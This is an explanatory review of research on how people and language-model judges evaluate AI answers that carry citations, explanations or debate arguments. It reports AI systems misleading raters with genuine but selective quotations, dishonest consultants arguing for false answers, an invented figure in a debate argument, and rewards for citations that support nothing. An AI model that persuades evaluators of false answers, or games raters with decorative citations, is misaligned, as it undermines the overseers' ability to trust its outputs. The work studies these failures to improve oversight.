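The outcome here is agreement between the judges and the model, not among the judges. It rose sharply when the judges saw GPT-4o's label. The last two rows show that they then rejected its "partial support" labels much less often, but were as likely as before to overrule a "full support" label when they found no support at all. They seem to have deferred to the model only in borderline cases.

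The two conditions used different questions, so easier questions could account for some of the increase. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-4o's own labels had a similar distribution in both sets.

To find out whether the original judges or GPT-4o were right, Thakur and colleagues asked an independent person to label 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the judges, both when the judges hadn't seen GPT-4o's label (51% versus 31%) and when they had seen it and rejected it (52% versus 37%).

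Some of this may reflect differences in strictness, since the original judges had marked 47% of the disputed sentences as having no support, while the independent person gave full support to half of them. Thakur and colleagues also found plain mistakes, such as judges overlooking a relevant statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or relying on what they already knew. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the study, gives an example about Taylor Swift's relationships. The answer claimed that her relationship with Jake Gyllenhaal had suffered from their age difference and that her relationship with Joe Jonas had been less fraught. The published extract from the cited passage discusses only Gyllenhaal, yet the judge marked the claim as fully supported. GPT-4o marked it as partially supported.

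We can't tell from the study whether judges who saw GPT-4o's label reasoned better or deferred to it, because Thakur and colleagues rechecked only the sentences on which the judge and the model differed. A judge who accepts a wrong label agrees with the model, so the recheck misses the errors that deference would cause.

Deferring to GPT-4o could have improved the labels even if the judges thought no harder than before. Suppose they simply replaced their own label with GPT-4o's on an extra 16 sentences in every 100, enough to raise their agreement with it from 56% to 72%. If those were typical disputed sentences, the independent person would have agreed with the new label on 51% of them and with the old one on 31%. The judges' labels would therefore match the independent person's on only about three more sentences per 100, and none of that improvement would come from better human judgement.

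The same habit lowers raters' accuracy when the model is less accurate than they are. On the 280 difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, the AI checker had been less accurate than the raters' majority vote. In the third wave, showing practised raters its verdict and confidence along with its evidence reduced their log-odds of being right by 0.32 (p = 0.004). A rater who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would then be right about 69% of the time.

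## What happens when the evidence is selective or wrong?

A model can lead raters astray without telling them its verdict, because it also chooses what they read. GopherCite's software can guarantee that a quotation matches its source word for word, but Menick and colleagues discuss several problems that this guarantee does not solve:

| Problem | Example | What the rater would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
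| The source is false | The search returns an unreliable web page | A better source |
| The quotation is out of context | A line about a novel supports an answer about real life | A reminder that the line describes fiction |
| Contrary evidence is missing | The model quotes one study, but several others failed to reproduce its result | The other studies |
| No short quotation could settle the claim | Fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam" | A count of the articles |

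A false answer can look supported if its source is unreliable, a quotation is taken out of context, or a relevant study is left out. If no short quotation could settle a claim, raters will mark it as unsupported even if it is true.

Raters can sometimes tell from the page title that evidence has been taken out of context, but they can't see a study that the model left out. Limiting the model to trusted sites would not eliminate bad sources. Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors, and that no list of sites would cover every claim of interest.

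### Supported but false

Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions plausible and supported, but 22.2% were truthful and informative. This gap shows how often raters can accept a false answer with a genuine quotation. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the test's 817 questions, reports that people answered 94% of them truthfully.

GopherCite's two percentages describe the same set of answers. Raters who saw the evidence accepted 59.3% of the answers, but only 22.4% were truthful by the test's standard. Therefore at least 36.9% of all the answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were accepted despite failing that standard. That is more than six in ten of the accepted answers.

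In one case, GopherCite was asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which a fireman does that. The quotation was accurate, and raters judged the answer both plausible and supported, even though the page title named the novel.

The Red Bull answer, "wings", shows how the format can favour a false answer. The false answer matches its quotation almost perfectly, and a rater can find a way to justify ticking "supported", while an answer denying the claim would have no page to quote. Menick and colleagues conclude that the format encourages raters to misread the instructions.

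GopherCite could presumably have given a true answer in this format by saying "caffeine" and quoting a list of ingredients. It avoided another misconception when asked what percentage of the brain people use, answering "all of it" and quoting an article debunking the 10% myth. Whether a system like this repeats a misconception may therefore depend on whether anyone has published a refutation.

Menick and colleagues also tested Gopher, the model underlying GopherCite, without requiring quotations. It was truthful on 31.0% of questions and informative on 82.2%, compared with 22.4% and 96.9% for GopherCite. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same (21.2% and 22.2%). GopherCite was probably truthful less often because it nearly always gave a definite answer, but the quotations did not make its answers to these questions more reliable.

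These verdicts can also decide preference labels. Suppose one answer is "wings", with the slogan as evidence, and the other correctly says that the drink has no such effect but has no good quotation to support it. A rater who accepts the slogan will mark only the first answer as both plausible and supported, and GopherCite's rules then require the rater to prefer it.

### One sentence, chosen to convince

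TruthfulQA shows that raters accept some bad evidence, but not how much the evidence changed their minds. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) measured this directly in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, using multiple-choice reading-comprehension exams. For each answer, right or wrong, a program selected the sentence from the passage that it predicted would be most convincing. People then saw the question, all the answers and only that sentence from the passage.

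In exams with four possible answers, people who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. A sentence selected by one of the best programs raised these figures to 74.6% when it supported the right answer and 31.1% when it supported a wrong one, so a single genuine sentence almost doubled the chance that people would choose a given wrong answer. Sentences selected by people for the same purpose were about equally convincing.

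It was still easier to find convincing evidence for right answers than for wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the exam questions had exactly one right answer, and the passage contained what people needed to find it. The result may not hold on the open web, where a page may state a false claim outright.

### When the model's explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used 200 claims that people had written to be hard to check, half of them true and half false. A search system found the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. ChatGPT then used the paragraphs to judge whether the claim was true and wrote a short explanation. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

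Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. One group had no help. The other four each saw one of the following: the paragraphs, the explanation, both, or two ChatGPT arguments, one for each side.

| Help | Accuracy overall | When the explanation was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
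| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |

(The last two overall figures are estimates from the split results, and the split always refers to the ordinary one-sided explanation, even for groups that did not see it.)

People's overall accuracy appears equally good with ChatGPT's explanations and with paragraphs, and explanations took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. This is overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer or evidence when checking would have shown it to be wrong. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed anything wrong. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that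 they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

When people did catch a wrong explanation, they most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx, New York. A better model would contradict itself less often, so raters would lose one of their main clues.

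The search system chose paragraphs for their relevance to the claim, regardless of which verdict they supported. This probably explains much of why people depended on them less, though the paragraphs also came without a verdict. GopherCite's quotations fall in between, because the text is genuine but the model selected it to support its own answer.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not reliably solve the problem. Accuracy on claims with wrong explanations rose from 35% to 43%, but the increase was not significant, and people took slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone. Each group had only 16 people, who together judged about 70 claims with wrong explanations, so all the figures in that column are uncertain by roughly ten points or more either way.

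The difference between paragraphs and explanations would grow if developers combined several raters' labels. If every rater had the accuracy in the table and made independent mistakes within each column, a majority of five would be right on about 85% of claims with the paragraphs and 82% with the explanations. On the claims with wrong explanations, the majority would be right only about 24% of the time, because adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each rater is wrong more often than right.

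### Arguing for one side of a real controversy

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and recorded each person's verdict before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. In one arrangement, called consultancy, the model argued for a randomly assigned side over three rounds, citing sources and answering the person's questions.

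Combining the published results for all participants gives the following:

| | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant argued for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the false side | 61% | 37% |

The final figures are close to the 87% and 35% in Si and colleagues' experiment, although the models, claims and participants were different. Even though people could question the consultant, only about half of those who were right at first and faced a consultant arguing for the false side were still right at the end.

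### Does it help to show both sides?

Menick and colleagues suggest catching selective quotation by having another model argue the opposite case, because the opponent can supply the passage that the first model left out. This could also help with negative claims. For example, raters could accept that no US president was an AI researcher if an opponent tried and failed to name one. A statistical claim, like the one about "foam", would need a stronger method.

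Si and colleagues reduced overreliance by showing people arguments for both sides. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Overall, people did no better with both arguments than with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument for the claim cited Wikipedia as ranking him third, and the argument against it cited Wikipedia as ranking him fifth. ChatGPT had made up the first figure, but readers had no paragraph to check it against. They could only decide which argument sounded better, which was how people most often reached their verdicts.

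Several later experiments gave people quotations they could rely on. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), each judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story the judge had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and the software highlighted any words they quoted exactly. Most of the debaters were students from a university debating team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

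Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. Each model wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Rahman and colleagues tested both consultancy and debates about COVID-19.

| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy with one side | Accuracy with both sides |
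| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |

Debate raised accuracy by about ten percentage points in three of the four comparisons. In Rahman and colleagues' study, most of the benefit went to people with mainstream views. Sceptics were right 69.0% of the time after a debate and 64.3% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

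*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares consultancy and two forms of debate with group deliberation, including deliberation between one person and two language models that argue for opposite statements. As its title indicates, debate helped the human judges correct their judgments but did not help the weaker models do so.

### Why the results differ

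Two earlier experiments seem to contradict these findings. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) also used long stories and two possible answers. Professional writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to decide and could consult the whole story.

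On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, people were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. This suggests that people benefited from seeing the relevant passages but not from reading arguments about them. The quotations came from both sides, so the experiment supports the value of two-sided evidence.

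The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges could decline to answer if they were unsure. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after reading the rebuttals, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the quotations. The differences were not significant, and the results showed no sign that the rebuttals helped.

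These experiments tested whether arguments improve on quotations from both sides. The later ones tested whether a debate improves on a persuasive advocate for one side, which is much easier to do. Parrish and colleagues' judges could also check the story themselves, while Michael's and Khan's judges depended entirely on what the debaters showed them. People in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right only 60% of the time without help, which left far more room for improvement.

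Perez and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion. In exams with four possible answers per question, programs supporting each answer selected a sentence or so apiece from the passage. People who read only these selections, about a fifth of the passage, were right on up to 73.2% of questions, compared with 82.3% for those who read the full passage. When a person instead selected the same amount of text without favouring any answer, readers were right on 73.5%. A neutral selection can therefore work as well as selections by competing programs, provided that whoever makes it is competent and honest.

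Few experiments show human judges two separate one-sided cases, so it is hard to tell how much the debate itself adds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made this comparison with a language model as the judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one side's case, 82.2% with two separate cases and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the gain came from seeing both cases, and the exchange between the debaters added a little more on the harder questions. Human judges may respond differently to the arguments.

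The debaters' skill matters too. GPT-4 debaters produced no benefit in Michael and colleagues' experiment, probably because they were poor at both honest and dishonest argument. About 35% of the text they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. As consultants, they defended wrong answers so badly that judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Current models are much more capable, so a dishonest one would probably be harder to catch.

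Michael and colleagues also found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence but has to find it first. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round.

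The experiments with stories could not test what happens when a source is false, because the story itself defines the right answer. On the web, an opponent can quote a better page, but a rater who doesn't know the subject still has to decide which page to believe. The COVID-19 experiment is closer to this situation, and debate there raised accuracy by only about seven points over people's initial verdicts.

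### What the second side costs

Debate did not require more reading than consultancy. Khan and colleagues limited both to 900 words, so each debater had half as much space as a consultant. Michael and colleagues let judges stop whenever they liked, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. If we treat each verdict as a preference label, that increase gives each label about 1.8 times as much information, by the earlier formula for labels with errors.

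But a consultancy is a long conversation, while GopherCite's raters had only one short quotation per answer. Adding quotations from both sides is the improvement that takes the least time. In the 90-second experiment, these quotations cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54, because people had less searching to do, and adding the arguments raised it to 57. Rebuttals take longer. In the pilot for the two-turn experiment, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of material and another 56 on the second.

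A full debate is slower still. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes per claim, roughly as long as a whole WebGPT comparison. At that rate, checking five claims in one answer would take almost an hour.

Whether hearing both sides is worth the time depends on how often the model is right. The consultants argued for the wrong answer about half of the time, but a good question-answering model should be wrong less often. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, one-sided help would have matched debate if it had supported the truth about 70% of the time. The same calculation gives about 60% for Si and colleagues' explanations and 86% for Michael and colleagues' human consultants (assuming that half of them argued for the right answer). Above these levels, one-sided help produces more correct verdicts on average, although its errors are concentrated on the questions that the model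 gets wrong. The thresholds assume that people would not trust a model more if it were usually right, which seems optimistic.

An ordinary preference comparison may give the rater some evidence for both sides if the two answers disagree and each includes a quotation. But the answers often come from the same model, which may make the same mistake in both or find the same misleading page. Neither answer then includes the evidence that would expose the error, and the rater has no reason to suspect that such evidence exists.

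Si and colleagues suggest showing people an explanation when it is likely to be right and the original passages when it is likely to be wrong. This would save time on easy questions and reserve the slower checking for the rest, but it requires a reliable estimate of when the model is wrong. A reward model trained on raters' approval would estimate this poorly on questions like the one about Red Bull, because it would have learned from raters who accepted the slogan.

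## Do raters favour answers merely because they carry citations?

A citation can make an answer look well researched to someone who never opens the source. If raters favour answers for looking well researched, training on their preferences will reward models for adding citations that support nothing. Two large analyses of votes seem to conflict on whether raters do this. Visitors to Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more citations, while researchers who voted on SciArena tended to prefer answers with fewer.

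### Search Arena: more citations, more votes

Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule, an answer's chance of winning depends only on the strengths of the two models. Miroyan and colleagues added a term for a feature of the answers, such as the number of citations:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + b × (scaled difference in citations)

The equation includes the models' strengths because a good model may also happen to cite a lot. The coefficient b therefore measures how strongly extra citations are associated with extra votes beyond what the models' strengths predict, and it was estimated at 0.209. If one unit of the scaled difference is one standard deviation, an answer with that many more citations than an equally strong opponent would win about 55% of the time. The effect was largest when users asked for an analysis, such as the pros and cons of nuclear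 energy, and was not significant when they wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers sampled about 800 conversations. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

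Users appeared to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, but the "irrelevant" category was broad. The model labelling the citations had no label for partial support, so it had to put a page that backed most of a claim into one of the three groups. Miroyan and colleagues found that some irrelevant citations were fabricated connections, while others pointed to loosely related sources or accompanied claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A user who opened one of the latter might have been reasonably satisfied.

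Longer answers also tend to contain more claims, and so more citations of every kind. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, larger than any of the citation coefficients, and the description of the citation analysis does not mention controlling for length. Some of the apparent reward for irrelevant citations may therefore be a reward for longer answers. The result for contradicting citations is also hard to interpret, because if they are rare, 800 conversations may be too few to detect a penalty.

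With the number of citations held constant, users slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), blogs and community sites (0.061) and social media (0.057), and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). One user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information to one that cited Wikipedia.

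### SciArena: fewer citations, more votes

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions. They left out ties, and every answer contained at least one citation. Thirty-one PhD-level annotators had judged the ResearchQA comparisons.

Their regression separates the number of citations from the diversity of the sources. They measure diversity with the Shannon index:

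diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that point to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites each of those papers twice, the number of citations doubles but the diversity stays at 2.

The regression also controls for the length of the answers and for how much of each answer's content is missing from the other, which is estimated by software that compares the answers' meanings. For SciArena, it also accounts for differences in model quality, either overall or on particular kinds of question. Its estimates of model quality rank the 23 models in nearly the same order as SciArena's own ranking (a correlation of 0.92), which suggests that the regression describes the votes sensibly.

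This table shows how an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More diverse citations | +1.78 (0.06 to 3.51) | +11.65 (5.31 to 17.99) |
| More citations | −3.55 (−5.34 to −1.75) | −6.47 (−12.88 to −0.05) |
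| Older citations | +0.66 (−0.33 to 1.66) | – |
| More mismatched references | – | −10.08 (−17.01 to −3.15) |
| Longer answer | −1.21 (−3.40 to 0.99) | +21.41 (13.86 to 28.96) |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.21 (1.00 to 7.43) | −0.22 (−8.66 to 8.22) |

The SciArena effects are small. An answer that would otherwise win half the time would win about 46% of the time with one standard deviation more citations. The benefit of diversity is even smaller, and its interval almost reaches zero.

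The ResearchQA effects are larger but much less certain, partly because there are only 169 comparisons. All of them are between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote each answer. If annotators preferred one model because it explained things better, and that model also tended to write longer answers with more varied sources, the regression would attribute the preference to length and source diversity.

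A mismatched reference is a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. The penalty for these suggests that annotators noticed the mismatches. It doesn't show that they checked the claims, because they could notice a mismatch without opening any of the sources.

### Why do the two analyses disagree?

Search Arena and the study by Hou and colleagues measure partly different things. Search Arena counts the sources cited, so a higher count usually means that the answer draws on more web pages. Hou and colleagues hold the diversity of citations constant, so their coefficient describes extra citations that don't broaden the evidence, such as repeated references to the same few papers. A researcher might find those extra citations distracting but still welcome a new source.

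The two are easier to compare if we take an answer that leads by one standard deviation on both number of citations and diversity, and add the two effects, though this is only approximate. In ResearchQA, the answer would gain about 12 points for diversity and lose about 6 for number, leaving it roughly 5 points ahead, which agrees with Search Arena. In SciArena, it would gain 1.8 and lose 3.5, leaving it slightly behind. The different measures therefore explain some of the conflict but probably not all of it.

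Another likely cause is how the platforms find their sources. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved papers, so a model that cites more has not had more material to work with. On Search Arena, each system does its own searching, and more citations may be a sign of a better search. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use a large amount of search material and 57.6% when set to use a medium amount, and it also cited more sources at the larger setting. The regression's model strengths account for average differences like this one, but not for the difference between a good search and a poor search by the same model. Voters may have preferred the better-informed answers, which happened to have more citations.

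Answer length could also explain part of the disagreement, since Hou and colleagues control for it. Miroyan and colleagues have released their data, so this would be easy to check by adding length to the Search Arena regression.

Expertise may well explain the difference. The researchers who voted on SciArena could often judge a claim from their own knowledge, while a member of the public might rely on citations as a sign of quality. But the two groups also voted on different questions, models and kinds of source, so the data can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of these other differences. Access to the sources is a weaker explanation because voters on both platforms could open them, though neither analysis accounts for whether they did.

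Both teams say their results are correlations. Hou and colleagues' analysis also cannot show whether raters prefer an answer with citations to one without, because every answer in it had citations. To find that out, researchers have to add and remove citations themselves.

### Adding citations to an answer

Raters trusted Sparrow more than the baseline that never searched, but Sparrow was also right more often. They may have trusted it because its answers were better, because it showed evidence, or both, so a controlled experiment is necessary to separate the two effects.

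Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of citations separately from the quality of the answer. Each of 303 people asked ten questions of their own and received answers from ChatGPT, cut to at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. These were small numbers that revealed a web address when the cursor moved over them. Some people saw addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others saw addresses found for earlier participants' questions, so the addresses were usually unrelated to the answer.

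People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The averages were 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation produced nearly all of the gain, and the difference between one and five was not significant. The gain was modest, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. It may also be less certain than reported, because the published tests count ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

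Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their statistics support this only weakly. In the main regression, a relevant citation adds 0.39 points to trust, and a random one adds 0.27 fewer, or about 0.13. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the margin of error on the 0.13 is at least 0.2, so the true effect could be zero. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for uncited answers (p = 0.38).

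The low rate of checking is better evidence for the conclusion. People hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). In the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked the same, so any effect on trust must have come from seeing that a citation was there. The low rate also makes the 0.27-point penalty for random citations hard to explain. If only the checked answers could lose trust, they would have to lose nearly three points each to lower the overall average by that much, but their average of 7.55 shows no such drop. Most of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups.

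People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking reduced trust. People who checked a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less.

### When people know only that there are links

Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was a mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time.

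Each reply gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three clickable links, or both. The links were real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. Participants gave their own final answer and rated from 1 to 7 how well the reply justified its answer.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Justification rating when right | Justification rating when wrong |
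| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what we want from evidence.

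The ratings are closer to a preference label because they record how good the reply seemed. When replies had explanations but no links, people rated right and wrong answers almost identically. When both also had links, right answers scored about half a point higher. So links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, provided that both had them.

If only the wrong answer has links, however, raters can score it above the right one. A right answer without links scored 2.58 for justification, while a wrong answer with links scored 3.90. The gap was wider for how far raters could act on the reply (2.56 against 4.59). A rater who had to choose between these two replies might easily prefer the wrong one. Part of the difference in justification ratings is fair, since a bare answer offers no justification. But a developer who compares answers with and without citations is likely to collect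 labels that partly reward the citations themselves.

Links also made people more confident in their final answers. When the model's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most people still gave the wrong answer.

### How often do people open the sources?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened at least one link in 318 of the 1,232 cases where links were available, or about 26%. They varied widely in how often they did so. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

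| When Theta was wrong | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- |
| No links available | 19.5% |
| Links available but not opened | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 37.0% |

People gave better answers when they opened a link, but they spent longer on the question, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were still wrong almost two thirds of the time. People who opened links were probably more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than the table suggests.

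How often people check sources depends heavily on the setting. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud in front of researchers while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources far more often (64%), possibly because someone was watching. A paid rater whose work the researchers review may also open more sources than an anonymous volunteer, although neither study tested that.

The favourable results may not apply to real systems, because the links in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, which found that inaccurate sources and unsupported statements were common. Poor links could still make people more confident, and people who opened them would find less information to correct a wrong answer.

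### Do language models judge citations in the same way?

Developers often use a language model as a cheaper substitute for human raters. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes one risk, authority bias, the model's tendency to favour an answer because it mentions an authoritative source. To test for it, researchers add book citations, website references or quotations from famous people to an answer.

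Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same pairs of answers as the human raters, once in each order. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained specifically to compare answers. The instructions asked them to consider whether the answers used citations appropriately, but they had no way to open the sources. These are the effects for SciArena, in the same units as before, with results that are not statistically significant in brackets:

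| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer | More content that the other answer lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four models favoured diverse citations more strongly than the human raters did. Skywork heavily penalised answers with more citations, while the number of citations made little difference to two of the others. The three general-purpose models also clearly favoured longer answers. When the researchers told the models not to let length influence them, at least 97% of their decisions stayed the same, so a simple instruction does little to correct this bias.

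On ResearchQA, human annotators penalised mismatched references by about 10 points, while none of the four models showed a significant effect. The models' lack of access to the sources can't explain this difference, because a mismatch is visible in the text.

Hou and colleagues then damaged only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. They replaced the publication years with future years or wrong past years, shuffled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses between references. Altered years and shuffled titles each made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer the damaged answer. Swapped addresses made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it, and the drop was significant for just two of the four models.

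A person checking a claim would care most about the swapped addresses, because each link would lead to the wrong paper. All four models also penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though a paper can't come from the future. The models seem to respond to whether a reference list looks right, and only loosely to whether it would help anyone find the evidence. This bias differs from the human one, so using a model as the judge would not remove citation bias from the ratings.

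### Which claims do people want cited?

If extra citations can be distracting, a model needs to put citations where readers want them. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which should have a citation. Editors had already marked the sentences for problems such as vague wording, doubtful claims or missing details. After removing faulty items, the researchers had judgements of 2,596 pairs from about 400 people.

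People most often wanted citations for medical claims. They chose medical sentences over those in every other category, including vague sentences (76% of the time) and unclear ones (66%). They also chose sentences that contained numbers 61.9% of the time. They chose sentences that named a person 51.7% of the time, little more than chance, although Ando and Harada say people typically demand citations for such sentences.

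The researchers put the same choices to 11 language models, whose selections differed from people's in some systematic ways:

| Kind of sentence | Chosen by people | Chosen by the model that differed most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked "citation needed" by Wikipedia editors | 58.7% | 74.8% (Llama 70B) |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 48.0% (Mistral Small) |
| Names a person | 51.7% | 41.3% (Llama 70B) |

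The excess for "citation needed" sentences is about 16 percentage points, or 27% of the human rate. Ando and Harada suggest that the models learned from Wikipedia which kinds of sentence attract this label. That is plausible, but the models may still be right to treat these sentences as needing a source, since Wikipedia's editors thought so too and have more experience of checking claims than most readers.

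These preferences may not carry over directly to answers from an AI system. The sentences appeared out of context, and an editor had noticed a defect in each one. Someone who reads a whole answer to their own question may care most about the claim they intend to act on, whatever its category.

The best models agreed with people on about 62% of pairs, which Ando and Harada regard as weak. But only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree. If people differ widely about which sentence needs a source, even a model that had learned the typical preference perfectly could not score much higher.

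## How are the labels used to train a model?

A rater may prefer an answer because its evidence is sound or because it has more citations. The preference label is the same in both cases, and it becomes a single number for training.

### From a label to a change in scores

Let d be the reward model's score for answer A minus its score for answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, sigmoid(d) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. Let t be the target: 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, then covers ties as well as choices:

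loss = −t log sigmoid(d) − (1 − t) log sigmoid(−d)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − t, or the prediction minus the target. The further the prediction is from the label, the harder training pushes the two scores. Suppose the reward model currently scores A 0.3 points above B, and so predicts that raters will choose A 57% of the time:

| Label | Target t | Loss | Slope | Effect on A's lead |
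| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A better | 1 | 0.55 | −0.43 | Grows |
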